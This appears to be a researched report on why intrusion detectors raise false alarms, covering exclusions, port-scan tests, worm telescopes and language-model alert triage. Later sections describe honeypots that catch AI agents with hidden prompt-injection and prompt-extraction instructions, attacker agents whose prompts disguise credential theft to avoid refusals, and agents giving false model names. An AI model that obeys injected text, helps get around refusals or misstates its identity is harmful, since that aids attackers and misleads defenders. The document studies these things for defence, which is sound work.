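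Capita's target for responding to such an alert was one hour, but the company had been missing its response targets since at least September 2022. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security*, reports that the security operations centre often had one analyst per shift. The regulator considered that isolating the computer within four hours would probably have prevented the theft.

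The regulator found too few staff and poor procedures, not analysts who disbelieved the alert, so this case is not clear evidence of alarm fatigue. But false alarms can delay a response even when analysts trust the alerts. At 10 to 20 minutes per alert, one analyst can investigate 24 to 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If more arrive, a backlog grows, and a real alert has to wait behind the false ones.

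Disbelief may have played a larger part at the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool flagged the malware and a team in Bangalore alerted headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted. They suggest the staff may have been sceptical of the tool. Target had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malware, a common choice among teams that fear a false alarm could interrupt the business. The thieves took the data of up to 110 million customers, according to a staff report for the US Senate Commerce Committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

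### Exclusions that nobody removes

Analysts can also stop an unwanted alert by changing the rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a rule that looks for a particular user agent, the text that identifies a program in a web request. A harmless application sends the same user agent, so a single copy can cause an alert with every request. One remedy is to add an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from firing on that application.

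In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, an August 2026 preprint, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined what happens to exclusions after they are added to rules in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Most of these rules apply to logs from individual computers, not network traffic. The study covers 8,234 revisions to the logic of 2,355 rules over nine years. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with narrower coverage and 37 with wider coverage.

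Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. About half of the removals happen within six months. They suggest exclusions last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique, although there were only 71 such cases.

One rule alerts when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware does before it encrypts files. Backup software loads it too, so the maintainers have added 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain. In October 2022 they excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders. They ask users, in a comment, to replace this with the exact programs they have, but the exclusion has not changed in three and a half years.

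The counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 83% of the detected additions that could be judged were exclusions, which would make about 1,360 of the 1,642 genuine. The method also misses some kinds of narrowing. The study covers only the public rules, and organisations that use them may have edited their own copies.

An exclusion raises precision by removing a recurring benign trigger, but it can lower the detection rate because an attacker who fits the exclusion raises no alert from that rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that an attacker without any special access rights could fit 64.1% of exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing the right filename. They did not look for attackers who had done this, but they cite Uetz and colleagues, who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a live company network.

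## What raises precision, and what does each method cost?

Like exclusions, other ways of raising precision miss cases, take longer or cover less. Precision depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio, so analysts can raise it by looking where attacks are more common or by collecting better evidence about each case.

### Narrower questions

According to the Stanford lecture notes, Sommer and Paxson recommend reducing the system's scope, preferring classification to a search for outliers, aggregating measurements over suitable intervals, processing alerts before people see them, and giving analysts background information that speeds up their work. The notes also include the suggestion to use machine learning to find out which features matter, then build a conventional detector from them.

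Narrowing what a detector watches raises precision if it raises the base rate. At Axelsson's installation, with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day, a detector with a 70% detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 has a precision of 1.4%. Now suppose that database servers account for 1% of the events and that half of all intrusions reach them. A detector that watches only these servers examines 1,000 events a day, of which one on average is an intrusion. It raises about one false alarm a day, and precision rises to 41%. But it catches only 35% of all intrusions, down from 70%, because half of them never reach those servers.

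A narrower detection rule can also lower the false positive rate. In the 2021 intrusion at NCSA, analysts took more than three hours to notice the scans from the compromised database server. A separate rule that flags database servers when they suddenly contact many outside machines would probably have raised few false alarms, because database servers rarely have a reason to do this. But it would have missed the attackers who took over ordinary accounts.

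### Counting over an interval

A single failed connection from outside is weak evidence of a port scan, so early scan detectors aggregated connections over time. Snort's scan detector, in its default settings of the early 2000s, flagged any outside address that contacted five different machines within 60 seconds. Bro, now called Zeek, counted the different machines an address had tried to reach, but for common services such as web and e-mail it counted only failed attempts.

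Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, compared Snort and Bro on one day of connection records from each of two research laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the much smaller ICSI. Both sites had set Bro's threshold at 20 machines. At Berkeley, Snort caught 12.6% of the scanners, and 38.5% of its alarms were false. Bro caught 15% and raised no false alarms, partly because the study's definition of a scanner included every host that Bro had flagged. Scanners had contacted an average of 21 machines by the time Bro raised an alarm.

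An attacker can also avoid a fixed-interval alarm by scanning slowly. A scanner that tries four machines a minute stays below Snort's threshold. At that speed it could cover ICSI's 512 addresses in about two hours and Berkeley's 131,836 in about 23 days. A longer interval would catch it, but would also give harmless hosts more time to reach the threshold.

### Letting evidence add up

Jung and colleagues wanted a test without a fixed interval. They had planned to train a detector on the parts of a network and the services that harmless and hostile hosts tend to contact, but in the logs they found a much simpler feature that separated the two groups. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connections fail, while most harmless hosts contact machines that exist. The final test uses this difference and needs no training.

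The test assumes that a harmless host succeeds in 80% of its first contacts with local machines and a scanner in 20%. A failure is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely from a scanner as from a harmless host, and a success is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 as likely. The test starts each outside host at 1 and updates a running likelihood ratio after each new machine it tries to reach:

likelihood ratio = 4^(failures − successes)

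The detector flags the host as a scanner when the ratio reaches 99, clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99, and otherwise waits for another connection. Three failed connections in a row give a ratio of 64, which is too low to flag the host, and four give 256. A host that fails five times and succeeds once also reaches 256. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method, called sequential hypothesis testing, in the 1940s.

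The threshold of 99 comes from the error rates the operator wants. For a detection rate of at least 99% and a false positive rate of at most 1%, it is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The test flags a host only when its series of outcomes is at least 99 times as likely from a scanner as from a harmless host, so the test is at least 99 times as likely to flag a scanner as a harmless host. A scanner's chance of being flagged cannot exceed 100%, so the false positive rate cannot exceed 1 in 99. This limit holds for any pair of success rates, provided they are correct and the outcomes are independent. The success rates affect only how long the test takes. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, the expected number of contacts would rise from 5.4 to 11.8.

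At Berkeley, the test flagged scanners after about four contacts on average, and never after more than 16. Of the 13,878 hosts it flagged there, 13,848 were scanners, a precision of 99.8%. At ICSI, all 286 hosts it flagged were scanners. It caught 98.4% of the scanners it could have caught at Berkeley and 97.3% at ICSI. On the smaller set of Berkeley scanners used to compare the three detectors, it caught 96%, with a precision of 96.3%.

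These figures need some qualification because the test looks for failed contacts, which Jung and colleagues also used to label scanners. They counted a host as a scanner if more than 80% of its contacts had failed, if it had triggered Bro, or if it had tried to reach certain ports, and they call their own argument "nearly circular". At ICSI, 80% of the scanners were labelled for their failed contacts alone. At Berkeley, 94% had tried ports that the laboratory's firewall blocked, so nearly all of their connections were bound to fail.

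The base rate was also very high. The test cannot decide about a host until the host has contacted at least four machines, and 83% of the Berkeley hosts that had done so were scanners. The test flagged about 1% of the harmless ones, the rate it was designed for. If only 1 in 10,000 of these hosts had been a scanner, the same error rates would have given a precision just under 1%.

For a lower base rate, the operator can raise the threshold and wait for more evidence. The table shows how many failures in a row the test needs for a given precision, if its assumptions hold:

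| Share of hosts that are scanners | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 12 |

When scanners become a hundred times rarer, the operator can keep the same precision by waiting for only three or four more failed connections. A detector that judges each event once would need a false positive rate a hundred times lower. Waiting delays detection, and each extra failure lets the scanner examine another machine.

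Delay also reduces coverage. Of the 190,928 outside hosts that contacted the Berkeley laboratory that day, 91% tried fewer than four machines, so the test did not classify them. It flagged about 11% of the hosts that Jung and colleagues considered hostile or suspicious. Each of the others did little that day. But an attacker who controls many machines could have each try only three addresses, and about 44,000 machines could scan the whole laboratory this way without raising an alarm. An attacker who already knows some working servers could also mix successful connections into the scan to keep the ratio low.

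A detector can be precise and still raise too many alarms to act on. The Berkeley laboratory automatically blocked the scanners that Bro found, 122 that day. Its blocking mechanism could not handle thousands of addresses a day, and the new test found nearly 14,000.

### When failures are not independent

Multiplying by 4 assumes that each failure is new evidence. Of the 33 harmless hosts that the test flagged at Berkeley, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. A crawler that follows an outdated list of links fails repeatedly for the same reason, so ten failures may be little better evidence than one.

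Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, tested the same algorithm on two weeks of March 2009 traffic from two university subnets with 156 addresses. Users there could run any software. Many ran file-sharing or messaging programs that accepted connections from outside, and these services went offline whenever someone switched off a laptop.

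With the standard parameters, the test flagged 5,071 hosts as scanners, and at least 2,383 (47%) were false alarms. Alsaleh and van Oorschot counted an alarm as false if every service the host tried to reach existed at some time during the recording. A scanner choosing addresses and ports at random would hit such a service only about once in 2,000 tries, so it would be very unlikely to hit one four times in a row. On another university's network, where most users could not install software, fewer than 1% of the alarms were false by this measure.

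The problem arose partly because the test could count the same failure more than once. To save memory, the version built into Bro deleted its record of a failed connection after half an hour. If an outside machine tried to reach the same switched-off laptop every 40 minutes, each attempt would multiply the machine's ratio by 4. After four attempts the ratio would be 256, based only on one laptop being off.

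Changing the parameters didn't solve this. When Alsaleh and van Oorschot assumed that harmless hosts succeed only 60% of the time, half the alarms were still false. With a 24-hour memory of connections, the share of false alarms fell to 19%, but the test flagged only 57 hosts in two weeks.

### Several tests in sequence

A different approach is to pass the alarms from one detector to another that uses different evidence. If both have to agree, the combined false positive rate is

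f = f₁ × (share of the first test's false alarms that the second test repeats)

If the two tests err independently, the second repeats the first's false alarms at its ordinary false positive rate, so the combined false positive rate is the product of the two. The second test repeats far more of them if both tests share a cause of error.

Suppose that two tests each have a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, that 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, and that the tests miss attacks independently, so that together they catch 81%. The precision depends on how their false alarms overlap:

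| Alarm requires | Harmless events flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 1 in 10,000 | 45% |
| Both tests, second repeats 10% of false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Both tests, second repeats half of false alarms | 1 in 200 | 1.6% |
| Both tests, second repeats all false alarms | 1 in 100 | 0.8% |

In the last case the second test lowers precision, because it removes some real alarms and none of the false ones. If 1 harmless event in 1,000 triggers every test, precision cannot exceed about 9% at this base rate, however many tests the operator adds. Each added test can also miss attacks. If an alarm requires five independent tests to agree, and each catches 90% of attacks, together they would catch 59%.

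A useful second test therefore needs information that the first lacks. Alsaleh and van Oorschot added a list of the services that local machines had recently offered. Their version ignores a failed connection to a listed service, because the machine is probably switched off. When they kept each service on the list for a week and started filling the list three days before the evaluation, false alarms fell from 2,383 to 633 with the standard parameters. The share of alarms that were false fell from 47% to 20%.

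The list has drawbacks too. It needs a few days of traffic before it is useful, and while a service is on it, the test ignores failed attempts to reach that service, including a scanner's. The number of flagged hosts fell by 1,928, while false alarms fell by 1,750. Alsaleh and van Oorschot regard the other 178 hosts as further false alarms that their strict definition had not counted. This is plausible, but they had no independent list of real scanners, so they could not rule out that some of the 178 were scanners.

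### Demanding more matches

Operators can also combine many weak signals and raise an alarm only when enough of them agree. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculates the effect of this in systems that monitor people, but the same mathematics applies to machines on a network.

In the main example, a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35. The chance of matching any 15 or more is much higher. An innocent person matches 5 attributes on average, and the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, which gives a 0.0226% chance of 15 or more matches. If the system flags everyone with at least 15 matches, it flags about 226 people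 in a city of a million innocent people.

A higher threshold removes these false alarms quickly. By the same formula, a threshold of 20 matches would flag 0.35 innocent people per million. Pollanen does not calculate how many real targets a system would miss, but it is easy to add an illustration. Suppose that there is one target in the city, and that targets match 20 attributes on average, with the same kind of random variation:

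| Matches required | Innocent people flagged | Chance of catching the target | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 226 | 90% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 53% | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 increases precision about 150-fold but misses nearly half of the targets. This is worthwhile if the operator can accept the misses, but the gain in precision depends on the attributes being independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 attributes form 200 groups of five, and that all five attributes in a group always match together. An innocent person still matches 5 attributes on average, but three matching groups are now enough to reach 15. The system would flag about 80,000 innocent people per million at a threshold of 15, and about 19,000 at a threshold of 20.

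Signals on a network often come in such groups. New backup software might change a machine's traffic volume, active hours, destinations and number of connections all at once. A detector that counted these as four separate warnings would overestimate the probability of an attack, just as the port-scan test did when it counted one switched-off laptop four times.

### Trends across many sensors

An organisation sees only its own traffic, and some events are easier to recognise from many places at once. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) describes how a telescope uses a block of unused addresses to observe events elsewhere on the internet.

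The older and still widely used version of internet addressing, IPv4, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A telescope covering 1/256 of them has 16.8 million addresses. If a machine scans at random, each probe has a chance of 1 in 256 of reaching the telescope, so the telescope sees it after 256 probes on average. The chance that it has seen nothing after n probes is (255/256)^n, which falls below 5% after 766 probes. Smaller telescopes take much longer. For a machine that sends ten random probes a second:

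| Addresses in the telescope | Average time until the first probe arrives | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 26 seconds | 77 seconds |
| 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 | 19 days | 58 days |

Seeing a scanner is easy, but a telescope receives scans all the time, and an early-warning system has to notice when a new worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has started to spread. A worm's scans grow in a recognisable way, so Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, proposed "detecting the trend, not the rate". A system that raises an alarm whenever the number of scans exceeds a threshold will respond to every burst of noise.

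Each infected machine infects others at a roughly constant rate while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected. If I is the number of infected machines, N the number of vulnerable ones and α the number that each infected machine infects per unit of time, the model is

I(t) = (1 + α) × I(t − 1) − (α / N) × I(t − 1)²

At first the last term is tiny, so the number grows by about the same percentage in each interval. If a monitor counts 100, 110, 121 and 133 scans in successive minutes, growth is close to 10% each time, which suggests a worm. Counts of 100, 300, 280 and 310 are larger, but they change by 200%, −7% and 11%, which suggests something else.

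Real counts are noisier than this, so Zou and colleagues estimate α with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate with each new measurement and allows for measurement error. The filter starts when unsolicited scans surge. The system reports a worm if the estimate settles around a constant positive value, and treats the surge as noise if the estimate keeps fluctuating or settles around zero.

The filter needs a fairly accurate count of infected machines, but the monitors see only some of them. Suppose the monitors cover 131,072 addresses, as in one of the simulations, and each infected machine sends 600 random probes a minute. The monitors then have only a 1.8% chance of seeing a given machine in any minute. Zou and colleagues correct for this. If C is the number of infected machines seen so far and s is the chance of seeing one in an interval, their formula is equivalent to

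estimated number infected = C + (newly seen machines in the next interval) / s

If the monitors have seen 100 machines and see 20 more in the next minute, the estimate is 100 + 20 / 0.018, or about 1,200. Dividing by 0.018 also magnifies random errors in the count, and smaller telescopes have larger errors.

In simulations of two real worms, Code Red and SQL Slammer, Zou and colleagues' system detected the worm when it had infected 1% to 2% of vulnerable computers. For Code Red, which they simulated with 360,000 vulnerable machines, that means 3,600 to 7,200 infections. Under the model, a worm that has infected 1% of its targets reaches half of them after another 6.6 of its initial doubling times, which may leave hours to respond to a slow worm. The real Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes in January 2003, so a warning would have left people very little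 time to respond. Zou and colleagues also had to assume what the background noise looks like in their simulations.

### What a telescope misses

Zou and colleagues hope to achieve a low false alarm rate by modelling worms precisely, as programs that spread exponentially and scan at random. Their system does not have to recognise a worm's code, so it can detect new worms, but only those that spread this way. They acknowledge that a hacker's intrusion usually has one or a few specific targets and in most cases follows no such model. An intruder who contacts only machines known to be in use never touches an unused address, so even a very large telescope records nothing. There is also no growth to measure if the intruder doesn't spread.

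Many scans fall between these extremes. *Scanning the Scanners* reports that about 30% of scan traffic comes from localised campaigns, which often concentrate on a narrow part of the address space. A telescope outside that part would miss the campaign. Localised scans also differ from internet-wide scans in where they come from and which services they look for, but many of these differences become visible only after researchers separate them from the much larger volume of other scans.

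Spreading the sensors out helps. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005), in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms*, found this crucial for worms that scan addresses in order, as Blaster did. A machine that starts at a random address and tries ten addresses a second in order would take, on average, almost seven years to reach a telescope made of a single block of 16.8 million addresses, but only about 54 minutes if the same number of addresses were split into 65,536 evenly spaced blocks. An operator needs many networks to cooperate for this, and they have to send in data quickly, even when a worm is congesting the internet.

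Telescopes also depend on IPv4's relatively small address space. IPv6 has 2^128 addresses, which Zou and colleagues considered far too many for a worm to find victims by random scanning. A telescope that relies on random probes would therefore be of little use there. A honeypot is more likely than a telescope to attract an intruder looking for a particular kind of machine, because it imitates one.

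### Sorting alerts with language models

Another way to deal with false alarms is to use a language model to review alerts, look up related records and select the alerts a person should see. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend such tools because they expect attacks by AI agents to produce many more signals than people can read. They advise AI companies with models capable of advanced cyber work to develop and test the tools with defenders and security researchers, which suggests that they don't yet consider them proven.

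NCSA's records give an idea of what a model would have to achieve, though the figures here are calculations, not results from a working system. After automatic blocking, 13,764 alerts a day remained. If all nine members of the team spent eight hours a day on alerts, at 15 minutes each, they could investigate 288, so the model would have to dismiss the other 98%. Even if it never dismissed a real intrusion, the team would investigate about 166,000 alerts over the 578 days and find three intrusions.

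If the team wanted one in every 100 investigations to uncover an intrusion, the model could pass on only about 300 cases in 19 months. It could wrongly pass on at most about 1 in 27,000 harmless alerts. Grouping alerts would make the task easier, since thousands can have the same source, but a simple rule can do that without a language model.

The model also needs information that the original rule lacked. The text of a scan alert alone doesn't show whether an intruder or a hired tester is responsible. The model might be able to identify the source if it had access to the security team's contracts, a list of approved scanners and the machine's history. But some of these records did not exist at NCSA. The security team had not documented its own scanner, so no model could have looked it up.

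Claims about such tools are hard to check because real intrusions are rare. A model that dismissed every alert at NCSA would be 99.99% accurate. Even if a model escalated all seven attacks that the centre found through network alerts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. Planting more attacks for testing helps only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

Checking a sample of the dismissed alerts would not reveal much either. If the team spent 50 of its 288 daily investigations on randomly chosen dismissals, it would review about 1 in 270 of them. If the model dismissed an intrusion that raised only one alert, as one case of cryptocurrency mining did, the team would almost certainly miss it.

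Attackers can also try to influence the model, because an alert often contains text they wrote, such as the user agent in a web request. This text could include instructions to treat the alert as harmless, which is a form of prompt injection. Apurba and colleagues studied defences against prompt injection in intrusion detectors that use language models.

A more cautious design lets the model rank alerts but not dismiss them. A mistake would then delay a real alert instead of discarding it, and a good ranking could let analysts see the most serious alerts within minutes. But this is safer only if the team eventually reviews the whole queue. At NCSA's volumes, analysts would never reach the bottom 98% of the list, so a low rank would have the same effect as a dismissal.

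## What have decoys and traffic fingerprints shown about AI agents?

The base-rate problem arises because harmless events can outnumber attacks by millions to one. A honeypot avoids much of this problem because it is a decoy machine with no legitimate users, so almost everyone who connects to it is looking for a way in. If 99 out of 100 visits are hostile, a detector that flags every visit has a precision of 99%.

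Harmless visitors occasionally connect to decoys. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises an August 2026 diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center about a decoy that imitated a language model server. Somebody found the decoy and added it to a service offering "free" models. A genuine coding agent then connected to it and sent a session history, file contents and a list of the agent's tools.

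Using decoys to study AI agents raises a second base-rate problem, because scripts and people attack the same decoys. If one visit in a million comes from an agent, a test that mistakes one script in 10,000 for an agent produces about 100 false detections for each real agent. Even so, decoys are one of the few ways to observe hostile agents.

### Instructions that only a language model would follow

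*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a decoy, or honeypot, that the AI safety organisation Palisade Research built to find AI agents that attack computers. The decoy imitates a server that people log in to over SSH, the standard protocol for typing commands on a remote computer. Reworr and Volkov modified Cowrie, an existing SSH honeypot, and ran it on 10 internet addresses in several countries. To attract attackers, they gave some of the addresses sensitive-sounding domain names and had the servers listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines for machines connected to the internet.

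They then used prompt injection as a defence, hiding instructions in the greeting, the output of common commands and some of the files that a visitor sees. In one example from *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a blog post about the project, a command's output adds that the password is the name of the first US president. Unlike a script, a language model reading the output can work out the password.

Before putting the decoy online, Reworr and Volkov tested the method on hacking agents they had built with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one kind of agent and 6% on another. Presenting the new task as an important message worked every time on both. Asking an agent to reveal its original instructions worked 40% of the time, so the decoy tries this only after a visitor has followed a first instruction.

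A person could also follow the hidden instructions, out of curiosity or by mistake, so the second test is speed. In 173 measured responses, the GPT-4o agents took 1.06 seconds at the median and typically answered within 1.7 seconds. A person needs several seconds to read and type. Scripts are fast too: 13,638 response times from bots on the live honeypot had a median of 0.69 seconds. Each test therefore rules out a different kind of visitor:

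| Visitor | Follows the hidden instruction | Answers within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Sometimes | No |
| AI agent | Expected to | Expected to |

A fast response doesn't show that a visitor is an agent rather than a script, so only the hidden instructions can separate a few agents from millions of automated attempts. Even if scripts passed this test by accident only once in a million attempts, the honeypot would have recorded about eight scripts as agents in its first eight million attempts. Such an accident seems unlikely when the test is a question about a president, but Reworr and Volkov had not measured how often it happens. The blog post lists the method's accuracy, precision and recall as still to be measured.

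### Fourteen possible agents in 16.6 million attempts

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. A copy of the dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, gives later totals through part of December 2025.

| | Attempts | Possible agents | Possible agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | 0.98 |
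| From then until December 2025 | 8,498,862 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Total | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.84 |

A possible agent is a visitor that followed a hidden instruction. Only three of the 14 possible agents also passed the timing test, and these are listed on the dashboard as confirmed.

With so few cases, the drop from 0.98 to 0.71 possible agents per million attempts could easily be chance. If the servers ran continuously, the number of possible agents fell more steeply, from nearly three a month to about one every two months. But total attempts per month fell by a similar factor, so the honeypot may have attracted fewer visitors of every kind.

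These figures also count attempts rather than attackers, so one agent in a million attempts doesn't mean one attacker in a million. The 14 possible agents came from seven addresses. Two of these addresses, which account for six of the 14, differ only in their last number and may belong to one operator. Among the other visitors, the ten busiest addresses made about 5% of all attempts, and one of them made more than 156,000.

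Some of the possible agents may have been people. Reworr and Volkov describe one that followed a hidden instruction but took a median of more than four seconds between commands, and often more than ten, and they think it was probably a person. Their example of a fast visitor is also ambiguous, because its median response time of 1.72 seconds was at the edge of the range they had measured for their own agents.

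### Why the true number is probably higher

The honeypot could only count agents that reached it, read the hidden text and followed it. An attacker who tried a million random IPv4 addresses would have about a 0.2% chance of reaching any of the honeypot's ten addresses. The listings on Shodan and Censys improve those odds for attackers who choose targets there, but not for attackers who pick a particular company.

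The decoys also offered only SSH, so an agent looking for flaws in websites would not have seen the hidden text. Reworr and Volkov add that more capable attackers may go after better-protected targets. They designed the honeypot for agents that act on their own, so it would not count a person who asks a chatbot to write a script and then runs it. Agents can also sometimes recognise decoys.

For these reasons, the count is a minimum for AI-driven activity against the honeypot's addresses, though three is a safer minimum than 14. The count is also from 2025, and it is a poor guide to how common AI-assisted attacks were by late 2026. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) reports that the security company had investigated dozens of them since May 2026, most in September. Those attacks hit real organisations and often involved people as well, so the two counts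 are not directly comparable.

### Have the two tests aged?

Reworr and Volkov based the 1.7-second limit on agents built with one 2024 model. A newer agent may reason longer before acting or run on a slower server, and the test would then classify it as a person.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a November paper about identifying attacking agents, includes the log of one agent built on the model Kimi K3. The gaps between ten consecutive requests ranged from about three to nine seconds. Most of these requests required the agent to write a short text, which takes longer than typing a command, but even a request with little more than a site's name came almost four seconds after the previous one. The honeypot's rule would have classified this agent as a person. This is a single run, so it shows that the time limit can fail but not how often.

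According to the blog post, attackers who add delays on purpose make their agents less useful for attacking many machines, and the dashboard would still list a slow agent as a possible AI agent. The second point is stronger, but it applies only if the agent follows the hidden instruction.

Some evidence suggests that newer agents are less likely to follow instructions hidden in decoys. Pasquini and colleagues hid a message in a decoy server that asked agents to report which model they were, using the same "important message" wording as a well-known prompt injection benchmark. They tested two versions of the message on five recent models, for a total of 30 runs. No agent gave its own model's name, and all of them identified the message as prompt injection.

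The Palisade method may still work despite this. The agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, often an empty message or a made-up name. A script would not have sent anything, so even a false answer could expose an agent. The test also used a published wording that developers may have trained their models to resist. Palisade wrote in its blog post that it expects to update its hidden instructions routinely for this reason.

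### Decoys that pose as the model

A decoy can also serve as the language model behind an attacker's agent. Running an agent costs money, so some attackers look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet, or use stolen access keys. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

When an attacker uses an AI agent, the tools run on the attacker's side and the model chooses the next step. The attacker's program sends the model instructions and a list of the tools it can use, so researchers who run a decoy model receive both. Sysdig, a security company, obtained the complete design of one attack tool because the tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request.

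Such instructions largely solve the problem of telling agents from scripts in the requests that contain them. The researchers don't need hidden text or a time limit, because the request itself describes how a language model should carry out the attack.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), a Symantec decoy of this kind captured an agent's full set of instructions in the summer of 2026, and the company published its report on 21 October. The instructions told the model to scan for targets, break into common web frameworks, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

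Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the request defined about 74 tools, including one group for controlling a network of infected machines. It also presented reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work, so that a commercial model would not refuse. A day later, a different address sent a request to decode a string that contained a script for installing mining software on what appear to be camera servers.

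The decoy did not run any of the tools, so the captured text is good evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not of whether it could do it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec's report doesn't give the number of attackers or of victims they compromised.

The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for open AI servers, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files. An ordinary script can send all of these, so the published figures don't show what share came from agents. The one captured set of instructions in 127,000 requests can't be compared directly with Palisade's one possible agent in 1.2 million attempts, because the two decoys attracted different attackers and the counts used different definitions. TechRadar presents the searches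 as a sign that the campaign is still active, but they could equally come from many unrelated groups looking for free computing power.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who tried to use its decoy model servers between March and May 2026. Two ran frameworks for autonomous penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The third used a coding agent with a made-up persona meant to stop it from refusing requests.

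These decoys detect only attackers who want to use somebody else's model. Attackers who pay for access or run a model on their own hardware have no reason to contact the decoys.

### Identifying the model and its harness

Once researchers have found an agent, they may want to know which one it is, for instance to tell whether two attacks used the same software. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Each can leave a fingerprint, a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes it from others.

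Earlier methods mostly identified a model by asking it questions. LLMmap, published in 2025, sends an application eight questions and identifies the model from the answers. A defender under attack cannot question the attacker's model, so Pasquini and colleagues build decoy services in which the agent has to reveal something about itself to reach its goal.

One decoy is a server that appears to hold passwords and keys for electrical substations. It uses MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. The visitor has to state which model it is running on before the server opens a session, as if the protocol required this. The server then requires three short texts, such as an entry for the operator's log and a note on how to undo the change, before it releases the keys.

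Agents often give false names. In one run, an agent built on Grok 4.6 first claimed to be GPT-4o and went on to give 41 different names in total, counting variant spellings as one. Many models give the names of older models that are no longer available, so the researchers compiled a list of common false names and take the first plausible name that is not on it. Across three decoys, this rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name.

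If the agent gives no usable name, a classifier examines its writing. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives unusual ones more weight, and picks the known model whose average is most similar. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on 15 models, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The ranges cover tests that left out one kind of attack task or one harness during training.

| Decoy | Stated name alone | Writing alone | Both |
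|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Desk for approving system changes | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of the accuracy comes from agents stating their own names, and an attacker can tell an agent not to. Six models instructed to give a particular false name did so in 92% of runs, and accuracy from stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The classifier still identified the model from its writing in 77% of the runs in which the agent lied, slightly below the 81% it achieved for the same six models without the instruction. It was choosing among all 15 models, but it already had writing samples from each.

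The researchers then changed the rule to accept a stated name only if they had writing samples from that model, which restored accuracy to 79%. But none of the false names belonged to the 15 models in the study, and the new rule would accept a false name that did.

### Passwords, time limits and parallel requests

The harness has less influence on what an agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues identify the harness from how it handles technical details. They built a decoy for managing software updates and used it to distinguish the harnesses Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code.

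The decoy's log contains three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses mask parts of a password or key before showing the text to the model. OpenClaw masks the password in a web address, while Hermes Agent leaves that password visible but masks the other two credentials. OpenCode and Claude Code mask none of them. When the agent later uses one of the credentials, the decoy records which one and whether it is complete, which narrows down the possible harnesses.

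The decoy also waits 150 seconds before answering one request. Some harnesses give up after a fixed time, and others leave the request running and let the model continue with something else. Finally, the decoy gives the agent several machines to check and records whether the requests overlap or arrive one after another.

This method identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. The published percentages imply 66 correct answers in 72 runs, so the 95% interval is roughly 83% to 96%. The evidence was firm in 44% of runs. In another 47% it only favoured the right harness, because the model could have caused the same behaviour itself, for instance by setting its own time limit. The researchers ran Claude Code only with Claude Opus 5, and used that model with no other harness, so they cannot be sure that they recognised the harness rather than the model.

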